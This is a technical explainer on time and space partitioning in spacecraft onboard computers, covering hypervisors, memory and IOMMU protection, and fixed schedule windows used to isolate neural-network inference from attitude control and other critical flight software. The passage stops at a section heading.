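# Time and space partitioning for containing machine-learning components in onboard computers

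## Why learned components share onboard computers with critical software

Time and space partitioning (TSP) divides one computer into compartments, each with fixed memory, devices and processor time. A small trusted layer of software enforces the divisions, so a fault in one program cannot corrupt or delay the others. Airliners such as the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787 use TSP, and spacecraft engineers adopted it from aviation. Research groups and software suppliers now propose using it to run neural networks on the same computer as software whose failure could end a mission.

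### What an onboard computer does

Engineers usually use "onboard computer" to mean the computer that runs a satellite's vital functions, though the term can loosely cover any processing unit on board. The European Space Agency (ESA) page *Onboard Computers* lists these functions: controlling the satellite's attitude (the direction it points) and orbit, executing commands from the ground, gathering telemetry on the satellite's condition, distributing the time, and detecting, isolating and recovering from faults. The instruments, or payload, create further work by producing data continuously. ESA's *Data Systems* explains that the spacecraft has to process and store this data before sending it to the ground.

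Mass, volume and power are scarce on a spacecraft, and every computer uses some of each. A typical onboard computer uses roughly twice as much as it otherwise would, because builders duplicate every module except the backplane that connects them so that the satellite survives a single failure. Merging two computers into one therefore also removes the second computer's duplicate modules. ESA describes a steady trend towards denser units that combine more functions in the same box.

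### Mixed criticality

The simplest safe arrangement is to give each function its own computer, which engineers call a federated architecture. ESA's *IMA Separation Kernel Qualification* (2016), the summary of a study on partitioning, lists these advantages: programs on separate machines do not disturb each other, the hardware boundary stops a fault from spreading, and teams can verify their programs in parallel. However, the extra computers add mass, volume and power consumption, and the data traffic between them becomes increasingly complicated.

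Moving several functions onto one ordinary computer reduces the number of computers but removes the separation between the functions. Spacecraft builders did it anyway, and earlier than aircraft builders. Bredereke reports in *A Survey of Time and Space Partitioning for Space Avionics* that attitude control and data management used to run on independent computers joined by a data bus, but have more recently come to share one computer. Builders kept such computers safe by validating everything on them at the highest level that any part required.

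Without isolation, all software on a shared computer must be developed as rigorously as the most critical software on it. Engineers match the rigour of development to the harm that a failure could do, and European space standards use criticality categories A to D for this. A computer that hosts software of different criticality levels is a mixed-criticality system. Suppose an image compressor, whose failure would lose some pictures, runs beside attitude control, whose failure could lose the satellite. One stray write by the compressor can overwrite the attitude controller's data, so a fault in the compressor could also lose the satellite. Its developers must therefore demonstrate its correctness as rigorously as the attitude control team does, and do so again after each change.

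With isolation, developers can build the compressor with the level of rigor that its own failures warrant. Only the critical programs and the isolating mechanism need the full rigor applied to critical software, and engineers can demonstrate the mechanism's dependability once for the whole platform. The economic case for partitioning rests on this saving. Any hole in the isolation undoes it, because the compressor's less rigorous development was justified on the assumption that the isolation was complete.

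A partition is one such compartment together with the program that runs in it. The trusted layer underneath is usually a hypervisor, which gives each partition something close to a computer of its own, so the partition can run whatever operating system suits it, or none at all. Bredereke adopts a distinction between type 1 hypervisors, which run directly on the hardware, and type 2 hypervisors, which run on top of an operating system, as desktop virtualisation products do. The isolation a type 2 hypervisor provides can be no better than that of the operating system beneath it, and that whole operating system would need qualifying, so type 1 is the relevant kind for spacecraft.

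A separation kernel does the same job as an operating-system kernel. John Rushby proposed the idea in 1981 for computer security. In Bredereke's comparison, programs on a separation kernel must all use the same operating system, while programs on a hypervisor can use different ones. Bredereke also suspects that separation kernels take more effort to verify, since they usually contain more functions. The two categories can overlap in actual products. The survey lists PikeOS, from the German company SYSGO, as a separation kernel that can equally be regarded as a hypervisor with an optional operating system. For a neural network, the category matters less than whether a partition can run Linux, which PikeOS partitions can do.

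### From airliners to satellites

The aircraft industry handles mixed criticality with Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA), which replaces many special-purpose controllers with a few types of general-purpose module on a shared network. Each module hosts several functions in partitions. The A380 has up to 30 modules of 8 types, hosting 21 functions from 10 suppliers. With IMA, airlines stock fewer kinds of spare parts, and manufacturers can certify hardware and software in increments.

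Software from ten suppliers needs a common interface to the modules. ARINC 653, a 1996 specification that an industry committee still revises, provides one. It defines the calls through which an application uses the operating system. It also defines a partition as a fixed set of a module's resources, with memory that other partitions cannot read or modify and processor time that they cannot use. This definition does not depend on how the program inside the partition was produced, so engineers can apply it to neural networks.

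Spacecraft ran into the same trouble later, a delay Bredereke attributes to radiation. Radiation-tolerant chips have larger structures and run more slowly, so for years a space computer could not hold enough software for its complexity to become unmanageable. As processors improved, validating all the software at the highest level became increasingly expensive.

ESA responded with Integrated Modular Avionics for Space (IMA-SP), a project that ran from July 2010 to December 2012. *Integrated Modular Avionics for Space* (Windsor, 2012) describes the project's design and trials. A partitioning kernel runs the partitions in a fixed cycle. A layer of services derived from ARINC 653 sits above the kernel, and the partitions run RTEMS, a guest operating system already well established in space projects. The project used three kernels: PikeOS; XtratuM, a hypervisor from the Polytechnic University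 of Valencia; and AIR, which the Portuguese company GMV and its partners built on RTEMS. All three ran on the LEON2 and LEON3 space processors.

The trials refitted existing flight software. Astrium split the software of its AS250 satellite platform into two partitions and designed a further split into four: input and output, attitude control, platform and payload. Thales Alenia Space did similar work on the central software of the Sentinel-3 satellite, and SciSys on a payload application named MIRAS. The refitting succeeded, with partial revalidation on a simulator, but it took more than recompiling because programs that had read the hardware directly now had to go through an input/output partition, which added delay. The MIRAS team had to redesign its software to request data in one of its time slots and receive it in a later one. The companies also ran into a contractual problem. An integrator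 depends on partition suppliers, who depend on a platform supplier, who depends on a kernel supplier, and Windsor's slides include the question "who is responsible if there is a problem?"

Bredereke is fairly critical of IMA-SP, arguing that it kept to long-proven space practice where the aircraft industry had made a more radical change. In Bredereke's view, the result suits satellites better than launchers, which often have no time to recover from a safe mode. In 2018 Bredereke still saw no partitioning concept for spacecraft that was proven in practice, but fentISS, a Valencia spin-off, now sells a rewritten XtratuM that is qualified for critical systems.

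SAVOIR, an ESA initiative to standardise how European companies build spacecraft avionics, also took up partitioning. After a workshop in January 2012 concluded that the subject went beyond software, SAVOIR set up a working group to define an avionics architecture, including hardware, that supports TSP. Partitioning did not fit easily with SAVOIR's existing software plans. *OSRA* (Jung, 2014) pointed to a difference in paradigm between IMA-SP's partitions and a reference architecture made of software components on one centralised execution platform. The specification that ESA and its partners approved in October 2020 accommodates both. *SAVOIR OSRA* (Jung and Panunzio, 2020) describes an execution platform with either a "classical runtime", in which a real-time operating system runs directly on the hardware, or a "TSP based runtime", in which guest operating systems run on top of a partition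 kernel. Companies bidding for a project declare their compliance with the specification, but a project can drop requirements it finds irrelevant, and nothing in SAVOIR obliges a European satellite to use partitions.

### What a learned component consists of

A learned component is a trained model together with the inference software that runs it. The model computes an output y = f(x; θ) from an input x, such as a camera image. The numbers θ, often millions of them, come from an optimisation that reduced the model's errors on a set of training examples. No programmer wrote down what the model should do with a particular image, and a reviewer cannot read it off from θ. On a spacecraft θ normally stays fixed between updates. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) considers training on board unsuitable for space systems in general, except for rather simple models, and recommends retraining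 on the ground. (ECSS, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, is the body through which ESA, national agencies and industry write common standards.)

Training data therefore determine the model's behaviour, and its output can be badly wrong when real inputs differ from those data. Deliberately crafted inputs, including physical objects placed in the scene, can have the same effect. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety...*, also describe problems with the software around the model. Developers typically run networks with frameworks such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. These frameworks are large, they usually need a full operating system such as Linux, and their developers did not follow the programming practices of safety-critical work. They also depend on many third-party libraries, each of which is a possible entry point for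 an attacker.

The other difficulty is that run time can vary widely from one result to the next, even though many networks perform the same number of arithmetic operations on every input. The software frameworks, and the graphics processors that often speed them up, are designed for good average speed, which doesn't guarantee the limit on the slowest case that control software needs. Running several networks on one graphics processor makes the variation worse.

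Some learned components are lighter than others. Klepsydra, a European company, markets an inference engine for constrained space processors as a leaner alternative to general-purpose libraries like TensorFlow Lite. A smaller engine reduces the amount of untrusted code, but the model it runs is just as opaque.

ESA's *PASSIONS Executive Summary Report* identifies Earth observation as the main in-flight use of machine learning so far, and lists control and fault handling among the subjects still under investigation. ESA chose three applications to test methods of verifying machine learning for space: processing Earth observation data, detecting anomalies in a satellite's telemetry, and navigating by camera. Their risks differ considerably, since an error in sorting images can ruin some data, while an error in navigation can affect how the spacecraft is steered.

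Mixed criticality is harder to handle with machine learning than with the image compressor. Qualifying a compressor at the level of attitude control is expensive, but engineers know how to do it. ECSS states that the standard requirements do not allow verification of machine learning for critical applications, because they were written for deterministic control algorithms. On an unpartitioned computer, the network, its framework and perhaps Linux would have to be verified to the same level as the critical software, which nobody can currently do.

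### Who proposes partitioning for learned components

Much of the case for sharing a computer comes from academic research. Nesti and colleagues assume the neural network is untrustworthy and put it, with Linux, in one of two domains on a single chip. The other domain runs sensing, actuation and a simpler backup controller under a real-time operating system, and a type 1 hypervisor named CLARE keeps the two apart. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small wheeled rover, both on the ground. They cite earlier projects that used partitioning kernels in drones and spacecraft avionics, so the isolation technique is much older than this application.

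The usual alternative is to give the neural network its own computer. Bredereke describes a spacecraft version in which a slow, radiation-hard computer runs the vital tasks while a much faster one processes payload data and may crash a few times a day. This design is simple and robust, but it brings back the extra hardware that integration was supposed to remove, and Nesti and colleagues reject it for systems with tight limits on size, weight and power.

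Suppliers have an interest in learned components sharing a computer with critical software. Design & Reuse's *Enabling Space-Grade AI/ML with RISC-V* (2025) presents a joint offering by SYSGO and Klepsydra for space processors, at least one of which was still in development. PikeOS confines the inference engine to its own partition, and the article says that an experimental AI module "cannot interfere with life-critical navigation software". This is a supplier's claim about its own product, and how far it holds depends on the processor, the accelerator and what counts as interference.

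By late 2025, no European space standard required partitioning for machine learning. The ECSS handbook is guidance, excludes category A software, and leaves each project to define its own standards. For category B applications, ECSS suggests running the learned algorithm and its safety cage (the rules, monitors and fallbacks around it) on hardware that limits shared resources, to keep failures from spreading from the algorithm to the cage. Partitions or a second computer could serve this purpose, and ECSS does not recommend one over the other. A binding standard may follow, as a chart of ECSS documents from October 2025 lists ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, a standard on machine learning software, as in production or planned (ECSS, 2025).

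### Three kinds of misbehaviour

In one of the handbook's examples, a spacecraft approaching another object in orbit uses image recognition to estimate the distance. If this estimator shares a computer with attitude control, it can do harm in three ways.

A learned component can corrupt the memory of another program on the same computer. For example, a bug in the inference library could write past the end of an array, into the memory where attitude control keeps its estimate of the spacecraft's rotation. Attitude control would then fire the wrong thrusters, even though its own code is correct.

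A learned component can delay other programs on the same computer. If its inference runs too long or uses too much memory bandwidth, attitude control may compute the right correction too late to be of use.

A learned component can also produce a wrong output. For example, an estimator may stay within its own memory, finish on schedule and report through its configured channel that the target is 40 metres away when it is 15. The guidance software receives a well-formed message from the expected sender and continues the approach. Space partitioning protects other software's memory and time partitioning protects its processor time, but neither checks whether the reported distance is correct.

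## Keeping each program in its own memory and devices

In space partitioning, the hardware checks every memory access against a table that only the hypervisor can change. Engineers decide the table's contents long before launch. The developers of XtratuM, one of the kernels in ESA's IMA-SP trials, have documented the process in detail.

### From configuration file to memory map

Each partition's developers first tell the system integrator what their program needs. A learned component needs memory for the operating system, the inference framework, the model's parameters and the tensors, the arrays of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. The integrator then writes one XML file that lists every partition's memory areas, windows, ports, devices and fault reactions (Masmano, Ripoll and Crespo, 2011, *XtratuM Hypervisor for LEON3*). All teams build against this file and the same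 hypervisor binary, and any change needs the integrator's agreement. If one supplier will not share its program with another, the second supplier tests with a dummy partition in its place and does not change the file.

Masmano, Ripoll and colleagues, in *XtratuM*, call the XML configuration file a contract between the integrator and the partition developers. Tools on the ground translate it into a binary table, so the hypervisor doesn't have to interpret XML in flight. Another tool packs the hypervisor, the table and all the partitions into one image for the computer's memory. Each partition is stored in the image as raw machine code and data, without the symbol names that could link it to another partition's code.

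XtratuM adds no new objects at run time, so a partition cannot obtain more memory than the configuration file grants. Inference frameworks, however, usually request memory while they run. Krodel (2004), in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, a research report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that partitioned systems need static code areas, maximum stack sizes and a fixed-size, fixed-location heap, the pool from which a running program requests memory. Developers of a learned component must therefore work out its peak memory use and reserve that much. If they reserve too little, a memory request fails inside the partition, but the other partitions keep their memory.

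Krodel also asks for careful scrutiny of the tools that assign code to partitions, at least for highly critical applications. If a tool assigns code to the wrong partition, the hypervisor will still enforce that assignment.

### How the processor checks an access

The processors XtratuM runs on have at least two modes. A program can execute every instruction in supervisor mode, but user mode blocks some of them, including those that change memory protection. Only XtratuM runs in supervisor mode. All partitions run in user mode, even the kernel of a guest operating system.

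A memory management unit (MMU) is a circuit that translates the addresses a program uses into physical addresses. It looks up each address in a page table, which records the physical location of each block of memory (a page) and whether the program may read or write it. The hypervisor keeps a set of tables for each partition, in memory that no partition can write to, and switches to the right set whenever it changes partitions. The GR740, a radiation-hard processor with four cores, has one MMU per core. According to Frontgrade Gaisler's *GR740 Quad Core LEON4 SPARC V8 Processor* (2024), each MMU searches a three-level table in hardware and caches 16 translations for instructions and 16 for data to avoid repeating the search on every access.

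If the table has no valid entry for an address, the processor traps, meaning it abandons the instruction, enters supervisor mode and jumps to a predefined handler. On the SPARC processors that XtratuM was adapted for, a 256-entry trap table specifies the handler for each kind of trap. XtratuM controls the trap table and the register that points to it, so a violation transfers control to the hypervisor before the offending program can respond.

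### A write past the end of a tensor

Suppose one layer of a network produces a tensor of 64 × 64 × 32 four-byte values, which fills a 512 KiB buffer. A mistake in a loop makes the inference library write 65 rows instead of 64. The extra row takes 64 × 32 × 4 = 8,192 bytes, or two 4 KiB pages, and the consequences depend on what lies beyond the buffer.

A write past the end of a buffer will most often land in the partition's own memory, such as the parameters of the next layer. The page table allows the partition to write there, so the write succeeds without a trap. In this case, the library has replaced 2,048 parameters with intermediate results. Parameters stay in memory from one image to the next, so all later outputs come from a damaged model until something reloads it. The partition still finishes on time and reports no fault. Developers can reduce the risk by making the pages that hold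 parameters read-only, so that the same write would trap. This does not protect one tensor from another when the library must be able to write to both.

Suppose the buffer sits at the end of the partition's memory, and the next physical page holds attitude control's estimate of the spacecraft's rotation. The first write past the boundary uses an address with no valid entry, so the MMU blocks it before it reaches memory, and the rotation estimate doesn't change. The processor traps to the hypervisor, which records the partition and the address and applies a preset reaction, such as a restart. A bug that wrote to arbitrary addresses couldn't change the estimate either, because none of the addresses available to the learned component map to attitude control's pages.

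An overrun that crosses the partition boundary looks worse than one that stays inside, but it is easier to handle because it is detected. An overrun inside the partition can go unnoticed for months, and only a check on the model's parameters or outputs would reveal it.

### Write protection on LEON2, full protection on LEON3

Older space processors had no memory management unit (MMU). Bredereke reports that the LEON2 has only two write-protection registers. The hypervisor can use them to stop a partition from writing to another's memory, but not from reading it. Without address translation, all partitions also use physical addresses, so the integrator has to fix each program's location before its developers can link it. The LEON3 has a full MMU, and XtratuM uses it to block reads as well.

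In the tensor example, a LEON2 would also protect the rotation estimate from the overrun. If the library read one row too many instead of writing it, a LEON3 would trap, but a LEON2 would allow the read, and the network would process attitude control's variables as if they were pixels. The network's result would then be wrong, but attitude control would continue with correct data.

Bredereke considers write protection sufficient for safety requirements but not for security against malicious software in a partition. Safety depends on the critical program's data staying correct, and copying the data does not change it, but copying does break secrecy. On a satellite that hosts applications from several customers, one of them could read another's images or encryption keys. IMA-SP accepted either a full MMU or a simpler block protection unit that at least prevents writes outside a partition's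 areas.

A program can do harm just by reading a device register. On many devices, reading a register clears a warning flag or removes a byte from a queue, so a stray read can lose data that another program needed. The GR740's designers placed each peripheral's registers on 4 KiB boundaries so that the MMU can allow or deny access to each peripheral separately.

### Assigning devices to partitions

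XtratuM assigns devices to partitions much as it assigns memory. The configuration file names the device registers and interrupt lines that each partition may use, and no two partitions can share an interrupt line. While a partition is running, XtratuM enables only that partition's interrupts. A burst of interrupts from the learned component's camera therefore cannot interrupt attitude control during its time window. The integrator can also give different bits of one register to different partitions, or limit the values that a partition may write.

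The driver for a device normally runs inside the partition that owns it. The hypervisor only has to enforce ownership and needs no device-specific code, which keeps the trusted code small. This arrangement also suits spacecraft, because their builders often design their own peripherals.

When several partitions share a device, Masmano and colleagues suggest that a single input/output partition control it and receive requests from the others through ports. XtratuM does not include such a partition, so each project has to write one. If attitude control reaches its thrusters through the input/output partition, that partition is as critical as attitude control.

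In AIR, another of the IMA-SP kernels, only designated system partitions may use hardware devices, and their drivers run in kernel mode. According to a paper on AIR cited by Bredereke, this is more efficient than using separate input/output partitions but harder to analyse and qualify. Because the drivers run in kernel mode, page tables do not restrict what they can access, so isolation depends on the drivers being correct.

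A chip's design can also make devices hard to separate. The GR740 has two Ethernet controllers, which an integrator might want to divide between Linux and a critical partition, but they share a management bus, so software using one can reconfigure the transceiver attached to the other. Frontgrade Gaisler warns that all software with access to such shared resources has to behave properly, which is hard to assure for an unqualified inference stack.

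### Devices that write to memory themselves

Many devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without involving the processor. A camera interface, for example, receives a destination address from its driver and then stores a whole image there. QNX's *DMA device containment* lists GPUs, network cards and sound cards as other examples. These accesses bypass the processor's MMU. QNX's *Isolation of DMA devices* notes that a processor can trap only the forbidden accesses that pass through it.

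Without further hardware, the scheme described so far lets a partition that controls a DMA device write, in effect, anywhere the device can reach. Suppose a Linux partition owns the camera interface, and a bug in the driver supplies a destination address in attitude control's memory. The interface then overwrites that memory with an image, even though Linux executed only legal instructions and every page table was correct.

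An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) closes the hole by checking the memory accesses that devices make, much as the MMU checks those of programs. It also translates addresses, which a guest system's drivers may need in order to work. If the guest does not have the physical addresses of its memory, it gives the device an address that is valid only inside the partition, and the IOMMU converts it into a physical one.

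The GR740 has an IOMMU that assigns ten device bus connections to up to eight groups, each with its own permissions. In the simpler of its two modes, each group has a list with one bit per page, where 0 allows access and 1 forbids it. The list covers a 4 GiB address space, so with 4 KiB pages it takes 2³² / 2¹² = 2²⁰ bits, or 128 KiB. With 512 KiB pages the list shrinks to 1 KiB, but the integrator can then set boundaries only in steps of 512 KiB. The check adds one clock cycle if the relevant part of the list is in the IOMMU's cache, and at least four if the cache is off or doesn't contain it.

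A device receives an error when the IOMMU blocks a read but not when it blocks a write, because the bus bridge confirms writes before carrying them out. Blocking a forbidden write from the camera protects attitude control's memory, but the camera driver may then treat the previous image, still in the buffer, as a new one, and the network would analyse an old picture. The IOMMU can raise an interrupt and record the address of the blocked access, so the trusted software should enable both.

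After a reset, the GR740's IOMMU lets every access through so that an external unit can load software into a computer that has no boot memory. SpaceWire, a data network common on spacecraft, can carry commands that write directly to the chip's memory. Its links need 20 microseconds to start, which gives the boot software about 4,000 clock cycles at 200 MHz to disable those commands or set up basic protection. Frontgrade Gaisler recommends that the first core set up the memory controller and the IOMMU before starting the other cores, and that trusted code on each core fill in its page tables before any partition runs. The chip's debug links have unrestricted access to the whole system, so flight hardware has to disable them.

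On a chip without an IOMMU, the integrator can keep all DMA devices in a trusted input/output partition, but this requires an extra copy of every image. XtratuM's limits on register values are a partial alternative. They could restrict a device's destination register to addresses inside the partition using the device, but they would not help with devices that read their destination addresses from a list in memory.

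### What it takes to run Linux in a partition

An operating system kernel is written to run in supervisor mode, where it can set up page tables and disable interrupts. A kernel inside a partition cannot be allowed to do either freely. The GR740 can run a separate operating system on each core without a hypervisor, but Frontgrade Gaisler states that this does not provide full separation, because any of the systems could switch off its MMU and reach the others' memory. It may be reasonable to trust four small, audited kernels not to do so, but Linux is far too large for that kind of audit.

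XtratuM solves the conflict through para-virtualization. Developers who port a kernel replace every instruction that could break the isolation with a hypercall, a request for the hypervisor to perform the operation. The alternative, full virtualization, leaves the kernel unchanged and catches such instructions as they occur. Para-virtualization is faster and keeps the hypervisor simpler, but it requires the kernel's source code. Masmano and colleagues, who are describing their own product, call porting simple because the changes affect only the layer of the kernel that deals with the hardware. However, somebody also has to maintain that layer as the kernel evolves. Developers have ported Linux and other systems to XtratuM.

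The inference framework needs no porting, because it calls Linux as usual and Linux calls the hypervisor. However, XtratuM's manual advises against self-modifying code. This could affect the frameworks that generate machine code while they run, so it is safer to compile the model on the ground.

Memory has been the harder limit. XtratuM's developers measured its performance on a LEON2 board with no more than 4 megabytes of RAM, which is less than the parameters of many image networks take up. The GR740 supports 512 MiB, which has to hold Linux, the framework, the model and all the critical partitions. Its successor, the GR765, raises the limit to 16 GiB. Frontgrade Gaisler's *GR765* (2025) describes an eight-core chip that was still in development and lists XtratuM and PikeOS among its supported hypervisors.

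The GR765 also makes porting easier by letting users choose between RISC-V and SPARC cores. The RISC-V cores have hardware support for hypervisors and can run Linux inside a virtual machine. They also have physical memory protection, a separate check on physical addresses. The SPARC cores remain compatible with existing LEON flight software. The chip cannot use both kinds at once, so a mission that wants the RISC-V hypervisor support for its neural network must also move its proven flight software to RISC-V.

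The isolating layer can take up little memory. In *Boomerang*, Golchin, Sinha and West (2019) combined Linux with a small real-time operating system on an ordinary PC-type processor. Their hypervisor assigns cores, memory and devices to each system at start-up, then leaves them to run on their own. It has less than 4 KB of code, and the page tables for a 4 GB Linux partition take about 24 KB. They kept Linux for its drivers and libraries, including those for CUDA (Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs) and machine learning, which they thought would be difficult to write and certify for a real-time system. The design gives each system its own cores, so it does not suit a single-core computer, and it was not built for space hardware.

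### Porting existing flight software

Moving the critical software into partitions takes work as well. *Time and Space Partitioning the EagleEye Reference Mission*, by Bos, Mendham and colleagues, describes this process for EagleEye, a simulated Earth observation satellite that ESA uses to test new technology. They moved its central software from a LEON2 to a simulated LEON3 with an MMU and split it into five partitions: data management, payload, input/output, attitude control and fault handling.

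The input/output partition alone controlled the link to the ground and the bus that connects the computer to the satellite's equipment. This added a step to each ground message, which was harmless because the ground link had no strict limit on delay. The equipment bus was harder to adapt because the old code required attitude control to request a transfer at least two 50-millisecond bus frames in advance. Once the programs ran in separate partitions, requests for thruster and other actuator commands arrived in the same frame in which the bus had to send them. The team rewrote the bus code to handle requests within that frame.

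Partitioning also duplicated software, because the data management and payload partitions each needed a copy of the library that handled telecommands and telemetry. The library was written in Ada, but the other three partitions used C. The team decided that a C version would cost too much, so those partitions exchanged simpler messages instead. Anyone adding a Linux partition with a neural network would face the same choice.

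In return, each partition could use a single programming language and the team could test it on its own. The team received the attitude control algorithms as a black box, as if from a subcontractor, and they fitted neatly into a partition, although the code that prepared their inputs and processed their outputs stayed in data management. But the debuggers were hard to use, and the team had to define some configuration parameters in more than one place, which makes errors more likely in the settings that the isolation depends on.

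## Dividing processor time into fixed windows

Time partitioning gives each partition fixed slices of processor time, so that a program in one partition cannot keep programs in the others from running. Page tables cannot provide this protection, because a program can occupy the processor for too long without touching a forbidden address. On an unpartitioned single-core computer, for example, an inference library stuck in an endless loop could keep attitude control from running at all. Time partitioning is simplest on one core, because programs on different cores can also delay each other through the memory they share.

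### The schedule table and the timer

The schedule repeats over a fixed cycle called the major frame. Each partition has one or more windows in this cycle, during which no other partition may use the processor. Lukić, Nöldeke and colleagues (2024), in *From Architecture Models to a Target Platform*, give a simple example in which three partitions have consecutive windows of 100, 60 and 60 ms, making a major frame of 220 ms. Integrators usually set the major frame to the least common multiple of the periods at which the partitions have to run. The Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* gives an example with periods of 5, 6 and 10 ms, which result in a major frame of 30 ms.

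The integrator writes each window into the configuration file as a start time and a duration. A satellite with a learned component might use this 100 ms frame:

| Time in frame | Partition | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Attitude control | 20 ms |
| 20–40 ms | Command handling | 20 ms |
| 40–50 ms | Input/output | 10 ms |
| 50–90 ms | Learned component | 40 ms |
| 90–100 ms | None (spare) | 10 ms |

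The first version of XtratuM instead gave the processor to the partition with the highest priority, so a high-priority partition that never stopped could keep all the others from running. Its developers switched to a fixed cyclic schedule for the LEON2 version, and fentISS still uses one in the current product.

A timer enforces the schedule. At the start of each window, XtratuM sets it to go off shortly before the next window, leaving just enough time to save one partition's registers and load the other's. When the timer fires, the processor interrupts the running program and jumps to the hypervisor. The program cannot prevent this, because it runs in user mode and only the hypervisor controls the timer. In the example, an endless loop in the learned component stops at 90 ms and continues from the same instruction at 150 ms. The hypervisor does not treat unfinished work at the end of a window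 as a fault, and resumes the partition in the next frame.

A window can still start slightly late. XtratuM sets the timer assuming the shortest possible switch, and it finishes any hypercall in progress before switching. The worst delay, according to the manual by Masmano and colleagues, is therefore the difference between the longest and shortest switch, plus the longest hypercall. On an 80 MHz LEON2, the slowest hypercall in their published measurements took 92 microseconds, to receive a 4,096-byte message. A learned component that made this call just before its window closed could delay the next partition by about a tenth of a millisecond. The late partition loses that time, but delays do not accumulate because XtratuM works from the absolute start time of each window. In the example schedule, the spare 10 ms straight after the learned component absorb the delay before attitude control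 is due.

The hypervisor enforces the schedule table strictly, even if the table is wrong. XtratuM's manual contains such a mistake. It describes a 200 ms schedule, but the XML file printed below the description declares a major frame of one second. With that file, the partitions would run for 200 ms and the processor would then idle for 800 ms. Bredereke lists a graphical tool, Xoncrete, that helps integrators build and analyse XtratuM schedules. However, Bos and colleagues named the lack of tool support for schedule analysis as one of the main problems in their EagleEye work.

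### Scheduling inside a partition

Most partitions run several activities. When the hypervisor opens a partition's window, the guest operating system decides which activity runs, usually by priority. In the learned component's partition, Linux divides the 40 ms window between the camera driver, the inference and anything else it runs. If a logging task takes 5 ms of each window, the inference gets at most 35 ms, because Linux cannot extend the window.

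Priorities therefore count only within a partition, which can disrupt software written for an ordinary computer. This caused EagleEye's trouble with the equipment bus. Before partitioning, the data management and attitude control tasks had high enough priorities to run as soon as their inputs arrived. Afterwards, each step of the exchange between them had to wait for the right window, so the commands reached the bus code one bus frame later. Giving the two partitions more frequent windows would have been an alternative to rewriting that code.

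A guest operating system also needs a signal when its window begins. According to *LithOS Bare-Metal* (Gotor-Ramos, Cuesta-Martínez and colleagues, 2026), the current XtratuM hypervisor sends a virtual interrupt at the start of each window to LithOS, a small operating system that offers the ARINC 653 interface. Periodic processes first become eligible to run at the beginning of a window. A process that became eligible halfway through would lose part of its intended running time.

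### How long an inference takes

Suppose one inference needs 130 ms of processor time, and an image arrives 90 ms into a frame, just as the learned component's window closes. The component waits 60 ms for its next window. It then computes for 40 ms in each of three windows and finishes 10 ms into the fourth, 460 ms after the start of the first frame. The inference finishes 370 ms after the image arrived, and the component spent 240 ms of that time waiting.

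In general, let P be the length of the frame, Q the partition's window in each frame, and C the processor time that the job needs. The job needs C/Q windows, rounded up to a whole number, and in the worst case it waits through a gap of P − Q before each of them. The worst-case response time is therefore

R = (P − Q) × ⌈C/Q⌉ + C

With P = 100, Q = 40 and C = 130, the response time is 60 × 4 + 130 = 370 ms. If the inference takes twice as long, C is 260 ms, the job needs seven windows, and the response time rises to 60 × 7 + 260 = 680 ms. Attitude control keeps its 20 ms in every frame in both cases, and would even if the inference never finished.

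The schedule protects the other partitions' processor time, but it does not keep the model's output current. A spacecraft approaching a target at 0.2 metres per second moves 7 cm closer in 370 ms and 14 cm in 680 ms. Even if the model estimated the distance perfectly, its estimate would be off by that much when it appeared, so the receiving software has to check the estimate's age.

The component finishes its estimate at 460 ms, but attitude control cannot read it until the next attitude control window opens at 500 ms. The resulting command then has to wait for the input/output window at 540 ms. By then the image is 450 ms old, and attitude control has to allow for that age when it computes the command.

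The formula assumes that the partition has one contiguous window per frame, that the inference has the whole window to itself, that switching takes no time, and that the request arrives just as a window closes. A request that arrives just as the window opens avoids the first gap and takes 310 ms. Switching time usually makes little difference, except when a job only just fits. A job of exactly 120 ms fills three windows and takes 300 ms by the formula. If each switch takes 0.15 ms out of the window, a small part of the job has to run in a fourth window, and the response time rises to about 361 ms.

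Integrators can shorten the wait by splitting a window. If the learned component had two evenly spaced 20 ms windows, with the other partitions arranged around them, the formula would apply with P = 50 and Q = 20. The worst case for C = 130 would fall from 370 ms to 30 × 7 + 130 = 340 ms. An example in XtratuM's manual splits a window this way, giving input/output processing two 10 ms windows in every 100 ms instead of one 20 ms window. Splitting cannot bring the worst case below 130 / 0.4 = 325 ms for a partition with 40% of the processor, however finely the integrator divides its time.

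### Gaps, late interrupts and lost clock ticks

A partition can behave almost exactly like a separate computer, except that it stops running between its windows. Bredereke calls these interruptions "holes" and points out that they matter to control software because the controlled system keeps running during them. In the example frame, attitude control does not run for 80 ms out of every 100, while the satellite keeps rotating. The designers have to choose control settings that keep the satellite stable despite these gaps.

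Interrupts are also delayed, because XtratuM enables only those of the running partition. If a camera signals a finished image just after the learned component's window closes, the driver will not receive the signal for 60 ms. For the input/output partition, the gap is 90 ms. If a sensor sends that partition 10 bytes every millisecond, 900 bytes arrive during the gap and will be lost unless a buffer outside the partition's software holds them.

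An operating system that keeps time by counting interrupts can also lose time while its partition waits for the processor. The guest operating system RTEMS advances its clock by one step at each periodic timer interrupt, or tick. In work that Bredereke cites, the ticks came more often than the partition's turns on the processor. A waiting interrupt is typically stored as a single flag, which records that a tick occurred but not how many did. With a 10 ms tick and an 80 ms gap between turns, RTEMS could miss most of the ticks in the gap, and its clock would run slow. The engineers solved this by collecting the ticks and delivering them to the partition when its window began. This corrects the clock but makes it jump forward several steps at once, so timeouts that should have expired one after another during the gap all expire together when the window opens.

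Such a jump can also mislead a learned component's developers. If they time an inference with an ordinary clock, they may measure 310 ms for a job that used 130 ms of processor time. XtratuM offers partitions a second clock that measures execution time, which is the right one for estimating C. Developers still need the ordinary clock to judge whether an answer is fresh.

The hypervisor slows a partition's response to events even while that partition has the processor. Gotor-Ramos and colleagues at fentISS ran LithOS with and without the hypervisor on an ARM Cortex-R5F at about 500 MHz. Software took 76 microseconds to respond to a hardware interrupt with the hypervisor and 12 without it. Switching to a more urgent task took 39 microseconds instead of 4. The true differences are probably somewhat smaller, because reading the clock in the partitioned version requires a hypercall, and the measurements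 do not fully correct for that.

They developed the version without a hypervisor for a laser-machining project in which the processor reads sensors, runs machine-learning inference and has to meet hard deadlines. They think partitioning may not suit some work with such strict timing. This version responds faster, but it doesn't isolate the application from the operating system, because both run at the same privilege level. An error in the inference code could therefore damage the operating system, including the part meant to detect errors.

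### What a switch costs

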